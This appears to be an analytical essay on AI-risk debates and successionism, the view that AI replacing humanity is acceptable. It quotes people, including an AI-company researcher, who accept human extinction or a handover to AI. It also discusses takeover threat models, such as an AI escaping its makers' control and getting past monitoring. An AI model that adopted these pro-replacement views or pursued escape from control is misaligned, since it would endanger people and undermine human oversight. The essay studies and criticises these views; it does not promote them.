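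Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, was the dissenter. "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" he said. He also said, "There is an option out there where AI is just a tool for us." Faggella told him he was brave to enter "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

Carson's first sentence states what he wants. His claim that the option exists is a forecast, because it assumes people can build very powerful AI and keep it obedient. So the factual question came up at a meeting about values, just as the value question had come up in debates about facts. Faggella's retort, as Samuel reports it, answered neither sentence. In his own talk, he said that we could "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "cosmic" questions. He suggested that consciousness might be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe,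 and that humanity might not be the best way to carry it on. Faggella was arguing against a defence of biology, but Carson had defended people, and a person can want humans to flourish without caring how many chromosomes they have. Shapira, for one, would accept uploaded people with no chromosomes.

The audience applauded Faggella loudly, and a couple of dozen of them went on to drinks on a hotel balcony. Some were transhumanists who wanted to keep a version of humanity going by changing it, while others wanted descendants that would leave humanity behind. A biologist hoped to merge people with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution and ours. He added that only a select group of humans would make it through.

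A researcher from a major AI company went further. He said it was okay if humans didn't survive at all, because AI had learned from human writing and so in some sense the human spirit would live on. "On the cosmic level, I'm okay with it," he said. Every large language model has learned from human writing, so his endorsement, though it sounds conditional, would cover even a model that turned the planet into paperclips.

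His statement is among the plainest here, and he made it over drinks to a journalist who had promised not to name him. An employee of an AI company would be unlikely to say it in a recorded debate under his own name. Samuel opposes these views and chose her quotations from a long evening, so the remark may not be typical of what people said on the balcony. Still, recorded debates probably miss people who would say such things only in private.

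People in the AI industry also debate a milder proposal that some of them call "handoverism". In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi describes it as planning to let AIs take charge, and asks how far the AI companies' real plans amount to the same thing "for the right reasons". The alignment researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak reject handing over control. The question of value comes up immediately in these arguments because nearly everyone involved expects AIs to be capable of running things.

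Ruxandra Teslo described a feeling of inevitability and helplessness among people who build AI, some of whom want an outside force to stop them. An OpenAI employee known as roon answered that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations which bet on the machines have done best. He could make this prediction about who wins without approving of it, and could even regret it.

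### Would a better-run debate get there?

Miessler complained that Hotz and Yudkowsky never isolated their disagreement. He wrote that debaters should find a point on which they differ, state their positions, listen to the rebuttal, and decide whether they have settled it before moving on. Instead, he wrote, they produce 39 versions of the same position.

His method would have saved Hotz and Yudkowsky a good deal of time. But the two points he drew up as a model, that we have time to adjust and that we have no reason to expect AIs to develop goals of their own, are both predictions. In his outline of Yudkowsky's argument, humans can't win against something far more intelligent and are therefore "fucked", so the only smart thing to do is to limit, control or destroy computing power. He took it for granted that losing would be bad and didn't list it as a point to debate. Under his rules, the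 two men could have settled everything on the list without learning that Hotz was content to leave the killing to future generations.

A debater can uncover this kind of hidden disagreement by asking an opponent to assume the forecast is right. If Yudkowsky had said, "Suppose I'm right, and in 200 years the machines kill everyone. Do you mind?", Hotz could have said that he minded very much but didn't believe the forecast. Or he could have repeated that it wasn't his problem, and Yudkowsky would have known that arguing about nanobots wouldn't help. Patel came close to this with his question at 1:18:45. Leahy similarly asks opponents whether they would publish an AI if they knew it was dangerous.

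People may hesitate to grant the forecast because that can sound like giving up the argument, and to ask someone whether he would mind the end of humanity because that can sound like an accusation. Hosts do both more easily than opponents because they don't need to win.

### The cases that come to light

The table includes these six recordings because in each one somebody made a remark about value that other people noticed. They are therefore useful for seeing how the subject comes up, but not for estimating how often.

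Collecting only memorable answers could badly mislead a writer about how common successionists are, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20 of 200 recorded debates about AI risk include a successionist, a speaker who would welcome the replacement of humans. If someone asks about replacement in one debate in ten, without knowing who thinks what, the question comes up in 20 debates, and we should expect a successionist in only two of them. In the other 18, the speaker says that of course replacement would be bad, and nobody quotes the answer. A writer who collects memorable answers finds only the two from successionists and may conclude that the question reveals one nearly every time, when it does so one time in ten. The collection also misses the 18 successionists who were never asked.

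The people asking often already knew the other person's views. Patel told Sutton that his perspective differed from that of most of his guests, and Sutton had given a lecture called "AI Succession" two years earlier. Verdon's founding text had disclaimed any particular loyalty to biological life well before Leahy or Hsu spoke to him. Reputation therefore explains some of what looks like the effect of a good question. Hotz and Grimes are better evidence of a question's effect, because nobody had invited either of them to defend the replacement of humans.

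The same few people also turn up repeatedly. Patel asked the question in two of the six recordings and Shapira in one, and Shapira also moderated or took part in three of the debates that aren't in the table. If hosts seem good at drawing out these statements, the reason may be that Patel is. The debates in Toronto and Berkeley, and Yudkowsky's with the lab director, don't correct for this, because they are prominent events and not a fair sample of the rest. It would be better to take every episode of one programme over a year and note whether the question came up, who raised it and what the guest said, including the ordinary answers.

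Without a count of that kind, people who agree about the facts can describe them very differently. Samuel wrote that successionism "is not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential, and noted that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were at the symposium. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the *Wall Street Journal*, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that the number of people who hold the belief "is small" but that they occupy "stations of great influence". Both may be right, since a few dozen people in the right jobs could matter a lot. But attending a symposium doesn't show that someone agrees with its organiser, and Carson, for example, was there too.

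## Do debaters' values explain their estimates of the risk?

You can often tell from a debater's values whether he will call the end of humanity a catastrophe, but not how likely he thinks it is. Still, people who would accept a successor to humanity tend to sound calmer than people who wouldn't, and there are competing explanations. Perhaps people who don't mind replacement never look hard for danger. Perhaps people who build AI come to approve of replacement because they would otherwise feel like villains. The economist Robin Hanson thinks the fear, rather than the calm, needs explaining. Debates may also push people into remarks about value that they wouldn't otherwise make.

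### Looking for danger

In these debates, people who accept AI successors don't generally give humanity better odds than people who don't. They would if people put less effort into looking for danger when they found the result acceptable.

| Debater | Forecast | Successors he would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Above 95% chance of annihilation | Superintelligences that care about each other and have fun, as a last resort |
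| Shapira | About 50% chance by 2050 that everyone is dead and the future is bad | Uploaded humans and some other digital minds |
| Lumpenspace | About 30% chance of no biological humans | Anything that does something interesting, as he expects any winner to do |
| Sutton | Succession by AIs or enhanced humans is inevitable | Minds that carry on our understanding and intelligence |
| Hanson | Below 1% chance of near-term extinction | Descendants of any material that build something complex |
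| LeCun | About as likely as an asteroid wiping us out | Nobody seems to have asked |

Everyone in the table except LeCun would accept some successor to humans, yet their forecasts range from under 1% to over 95%. The forecasts concern different events, so they can be compared only roughly. Sutton and Lumpenspace expect humans to be displaced and are relaxed about it.

Values may still affect how carefully people check their estimates. Hotz's own assumptions about growth imply the danger is much closer than the 1,000 years he gave, and someone who saw the danger as his problem might have done the calculation. This is only suggestive, because people also make mistakes about things they care about very much.

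Speakers can also lower their P(doom) by not counting replacement by good successors as "doom", so a question with a fixed definition is a better test. The economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that left fewer than 5,000 humans alive. According to a press report that Hanson quotes in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023), the median expert said 3.9% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Nobody could lower their estimate by counting machines as our heirs, yet the experts' median was about ten times the superforecasters'. The report suggests that people who already think AI is important are more likely to go into the field, which would explain the gap without any difference in how much the two groups value humanity.

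### From discomfort to approval

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, published in October 2025, Kulveit reverses the order. He thinks people feel the danger first and approve of replacement later. His mechanism has five steps:

1. Most people who build advanced AI know the basic argument that it could end badly, and they go on building it.
2. Almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story, so this is uncomfortable. They may also feel sad about becoming obsolete, dread a universe without value, want to be on the winning side, and believe from long experience that technology makes life better.
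3. People try out ideas on one another, mostly by recombining old ones. Most of these ideas go nowhere, but one that relieves the discomfort is likely to spread, whether or not it is true.
4. The most successful ideas will therefore be ones on which people who work on AI are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good.
5. Successionism meets all three conditions. Its supporters can draw on old complaints about human cruelty, the thought that AIs are our children, talk of destiny, and the Italian Futurists' admiration for strength and speed.

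The second step is based on predictive processing, a theory that the brain keeps predicting what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. Kulveit extends this theory to conflicts between a person's own beliefs.

Kulveit's evidence is a collection of quotations from Moravec, Sutton, Faggella, Andreessen, Verdon's founding text and others. They show that the ideas exist, but not that anyone adopted them to ease a bad conscience. To show that, you would need to know what the same people thought before. Kulveit says he is examining why the ideas might spread, not whether they are true, though he believes they are false and dangerous.

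Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to AI development, and to grow as advanced AI gets nearer. Sutton, Verdon and the researcher on the hotel balcony in Samuel's article all work in AI, which fits the first prediction. But in 1988 Moravec was already cheerful about humanity's last century, and Sutton was advising people to lose their "sense of entitlement" before AlphaGo's major victories. Kulveit can answer that later converts borrow from earlier enthusiasts, but then his explanation fits the converts better than Sutton.

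People can relieve the same discomfort in other ways. Kulveit mentions telling yourself that it's better if the good guys build AI first, that you have to be close to the work to make it safe, or that the risk isn't that high. LeCun and Bengio both helped to create deep learning and knew the arguments about risk, yet they took opposite sides in Toronto. If the same discomfort can lead to denial, approval or alarm, it doesn't explain why a particular person responded in one of these ways and not another.

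One reader of the essay doubted that successionists feel the discomfort at all, and thought most of them never seriously consider the downside because they are used to progress turning out well. Sutton is puzzled by other people's strong feelings, and he sounds more like someone who never felt the dread than someone who talked himself out of it. Grimes took the side of humans once she had children, which is the opposite of the shift Kulveit describes.

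### Fear of the future

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (April 2023), Hanson argues that people would fear almost any distant future if they could see it clearly. Human cultures vary enormously, and over the last 100,000 years they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's pace, twenty years would bring as much cultural change as a thousand years would now. Even without AI, people could live to see their "unaligned" grandchildren run a world whose values appal them.

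Hanson grants that this isn't quite the disaster people fear most, in which a single AI suddenly improves itself (which he calls "foom"), conquers everything and kills us all. In the foom story, he says, our descendants consist of metal and mathematics, change comes much faster, and the winner is less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. One reader remarked that he hadn't clearly highlighted another difference, that all humans die. A second reader objected that he and his friends welcome new technology in general and fear this one because humans have wiped out many less intelligent species. Hanson's theory doesn't easily explain such people, or Shapira, who calls himself a transhumanist and was "e/acc at heart".

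In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), Hanson attributed fear of AI partly to prejudice against "the very idea of a metal mind" and partly to ignorance of what future AIs will be like. He also recorded 14 conversations about AI risk and noticed that the guests who felt most loyal to humans as against AIs expected AIs to be more selfish, more deceptive and better at plotting together. These guests also expected human values to change slowly and within limits. He concluded that this loyalty, which he calls partiality, was an important cause of the other opinions, because otherwise it would be puzzling that they went together. He accepted that seeing AIs as different could also lead people to side with humans.

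A single factual belief could also produce these bundles of views. A commenter suggested that Hanson assumes AIs will have values, while many of his guests expect something more like grey goo, a hypothetical swarm of tiny machines that turns everything into copies of itself. Someone who expects grey goo will naturally doubt that it would keep its promises, see no worth in its experiences and side with humans. Hanson was also reporting an impression of guests he had invited, not a measurement. He opens the essay with a YouGov survey of 20,810 American adults, in which 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Younger people seemed more concerned than older ones, which you would not expect if the concern were mostly fear of change.

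The conversations are better evidence than Hanson's summary of them. The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased three of them in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, so the wording is mostly his. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI will very likely destroy everything of value, told Hanson that he usually has to persuade people of things Hanson already believed. He added that most people who believed them would oppose AI. Hanson replied that most people would oppose all change if they understood how strange the future will be. The two men agreed that AI would eventually make the world very strange but disagreed about whether to allow that.

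But they disagreed about what the AIs would be like. Hanson expected AIs to inherit many of our values, because companies will sell products that behave the way customers like. He thought AIs would carry on our arguments about Plato and Aristotle, and sincerely care about them. Mowshowitz said we don't know how to make that happen. He asked how bad the future would have to be before Hanson wished we had never built AI. Hanson said it would have to be worse than one in which we lived a while longer and then went extinct. He found such judgments very hard to make, but admitted he would be disappointed by a completely uniform future.

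Katja Grace, an AI researcher, asked Hanson about a machine that has no experiences and just tries to make a number go up. Hanson thought that conscious machines would be cheap to make and that customers would pay at least 5% more for them. Grace thought people might prefer assistants and cooks that felt nothing. Hanson's comfort with his successors therefore depended partly on a guess about what customers would want.

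Hanson also argued that evolution gives us no reason to be loyal to humans over AIs. It explains why we favour our families, since helping them spreads our genes and ideas, but he thought it gives no such reason to favour biological minds over artificial ones, because AIs could carry our ideas into places we can't go. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered that evolution can't settle which loyalties we ought to have. He also distinguished wanting your group to dominate from wanting it to go on existing, and expected far more people to support the second.

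Lantz thought that someone who fears doom could reply that they worry about catastrophes that leave a civilisation stuck for good, "rocks in front of our canoe, not distant shores". He noticed that Hanson himself fears one such catastrophe, in which people coordinate to stop change and never leave the solar system.

Robin Hanson is right that value drift is a problem, but his opponents are more afraid of AI killing people soon. In the comments on Grace's post about their conversation, *Robin Hanson and I Talk About AI Risk*, one reader felt much more responsible for the near future than for the distant one. On that view, the drift of values over centuries is no reason to accept being murdered by machines within a decade. Another reader defended Hanson, arguing that values would drift even if every AI were as well aligned as a person, so solving alignment wouldn't solve his problem. But this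 reader also wanted to spend more than ten years out of a billion thinking about it before letting evolution take over.

### Hanson against Shapira

Hanson's debate with Shapira, released on 8 July 2024, suggests that their estimates of the risk differ because they disagree about facts rather than values. Shapira (2024), in *Robin Hanson vs. Liron Shapira*, puts his own P(doom) at around 50% and Hanson's below 1%. He published the 30% of the debate he found most substantive in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*. Nobody in those clips argues that replacement would be good, and the two cruxes Shapira names are both about facts. One is whether a single mind can become vastly better than humans at reaching goals, and the other is whether economic data will give us enough warning.

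Hanson thought AIs might not do most jobs by 2100, and planned to watch for them to start taking over work faster. Shapira compared this to tigers waiting for the Industrial Revolution to show up in the figures before adapting.

Hanson reached his low number by listing seven things that would have to happen. A weak system would have to improve itself enormously, and across many fields at once. People would have to fail to notice and stop it. It would have to have goals and act on them, escape its makers' control, and have values that differ from theirs. Other AIs would also have to fail to notice and oppose its grab for power. If each of these were 50% likely and independent of the others, the chance of all seven would be 1 in 128, or about 0.8%.

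Shapira objected that the seven assumptions aren't independent. For example, a system that has improved itself enormously and doesn't share our values has probably already got past our monitoring. If the first assumption is 50% likely and each of the other six is 90% likely given the earlier ones, the chance of all seven is about 27%. Hanson replied, reasonably, that Shapira would have to say what single event makes them all come true together. Shapira's answer is a huge gap in intelligence, which Hanson doesn't expect.

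Hanson also wanted humans and AIs to share courts, banks and employers, so that the AIs would feel ties to us and be less likely to kill us all. He would have had no reason to propose this if he didn't care whether they killed us. Shapira doubted that it would work, and cited his grandfather's family, Jews in Poland whom the law did not protect.

Hanson had already said that his forecast didn't depend on his sympathies. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he wrote that even if he felt much more partial to humans, he would think it far too early for strong regulation, because the arguments for an imminent apocalypse require too many unlikely things to coincide. Someone devoted to humanity could multiply the same seven numbers and agree with him. But his opponents can also say that their forecasts don't depend on their loyalties.

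### Pressure from an opponent

Hotz best fits the idea that speakers turn to value when they run out of other replies, since he left the problem to future generations only after granting that it might arise. But he took much the same position with Fridman that year, when he had no opponent. Others were under even less pressure. Sutton and Verdon had made their views public beforehand, and Grimes raised the subject herself. Near the start of his debate, before Shapira had put him in any difficulty, Lumpenspace said he was fine with being superseded.

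Opponents influence how speakers word their views, as Shapira did when he restated Lumpenspace's position and let him accept or correct it. Pressure can also make a speaker more moderate. Verdon admitted when Leahy questioned him that he valued something besides growth, though critics complained that pushing a value to its limit would embarrass anyone.

Hanson told Aaronson that when he pressed worried people on foom, a great many of them also gave up their argument and said the real problem was that AI would be different from us. Hanson took this to be their true reason. They may just as well have turned to a second argument when they had trouble defending the first, or have held both all along.

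### When approval follows from a forecast

Several successionists are calm about the future because of what they expect AIs to be like. Lumpenspace, who rejects the orthogonality thesis as a guide to real AIs, expects the ones that win out to have interesting goals, and Verdon expects them to be conscious. Someone with ordinary values who believed either of these things would worry less and might well come to approve of that future.

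You can test whether values explain the disagreement by asking the same speaker to judge a different future. Lumpenspace saw no value in the universe of paperclips that Shapira described, and Hanson would be disappointed by endless uniformity. Both sound much like their opponents when judging these futures, so a good part of their approval of replacing humans seems to depend on what they expect to follow.

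Aaronson's views show that a similar belief needn't lead to successionism. He found it hard to imagine something clever enough to take over the world and yet uninteresting. But he sympathised with people who don't want to be wiped out, and thought that even a few percent chance of foom deserved serious resources.

This explanation doesn't work for everyone. Hotz accepted the orthogonality thesis, and Sutton's view of goals is close to it, so neither can assume that intelligence brings good values. Sutton's optimism depends more on what he values, such as design.

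Hopeful beliefs about AI may be wishful thinking. Readers of *[Linkpost] What Are Reasonable AI Fears*, a discussion of Hanson's Quillette essay, disagreed about whether people can choose an AI's values. One thought GPT-4's good behaviour showed that its makers had roughly done so, and considered it unlikely that the model was deceiving everyone. Another thought this was completely impossible with current technology. Someone who already likes the idea of artificial descendants will find the first opinion easier to accept.

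### Motives and forecasts

A single recording can't show whether a speaker's forecast or values came first, because the speaker already had both by then. That would take evidence of how people's views changed over time. Grimes is the only speaker who describes such a change. If values drive estimates, her estimate of the danger should have risen after she had children, but the transcript contains no figure from before or after. Sutton's forecast and his approval both grew firmer over about ten years, but any of the explanations could account for that.

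Even proof of a motive wouldn't show that a forecast was wrong. Suppose a surgeon who earns more by operating says you need an operation. Her interest is a good reason to get a second opinion, but it isn't evidence that you are well. If she would have said the same thing whatever the scan showed, her advice isn't evidence either way. But if she shows you the scan, someone else can read it. Hanson's seven assumptions can be checked in the same way. You can ask whether monitoring would fail without knowing how Hanson feels about artificial descendants.

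The same is true of people who predict doom. One reader of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* said that you could write a very similar essay about AI safety, and that it was bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments. Such an essay is easy to imagine, since a person who warns of the end of the world is also the hero of the story. Someone, evidently Kulveit, replied that he had some similar concerns about ideas of doom and had made notes on them. He added that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, almost regardless of the ideology. If he is right, such an explanation would weaken even a true belief, so the loss of confidence doesn't show that the belief was false.

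Hanson applied this to himself. He wrote that being on the autistic spectrum plausibly makes him less horrified than most people by strange ways of thinking, but correctly added that "this doesn't obviously make me wrong".

Explaining where a belief came from can weaken a moral intuition more than a forecast, because often the only support for the intuition is the feeling itself. Hanson argues that we favor humans over machines because we misapply an instinct about rival groups to a new case. Anyone who sides with humans only because of that feeling should take his argument seriously. Kulveit gives a reason that doesn't depend on the feeling, which is that most people want their children to inherit the future, and the main ways to replace humanity against their wishes are force and trickery.
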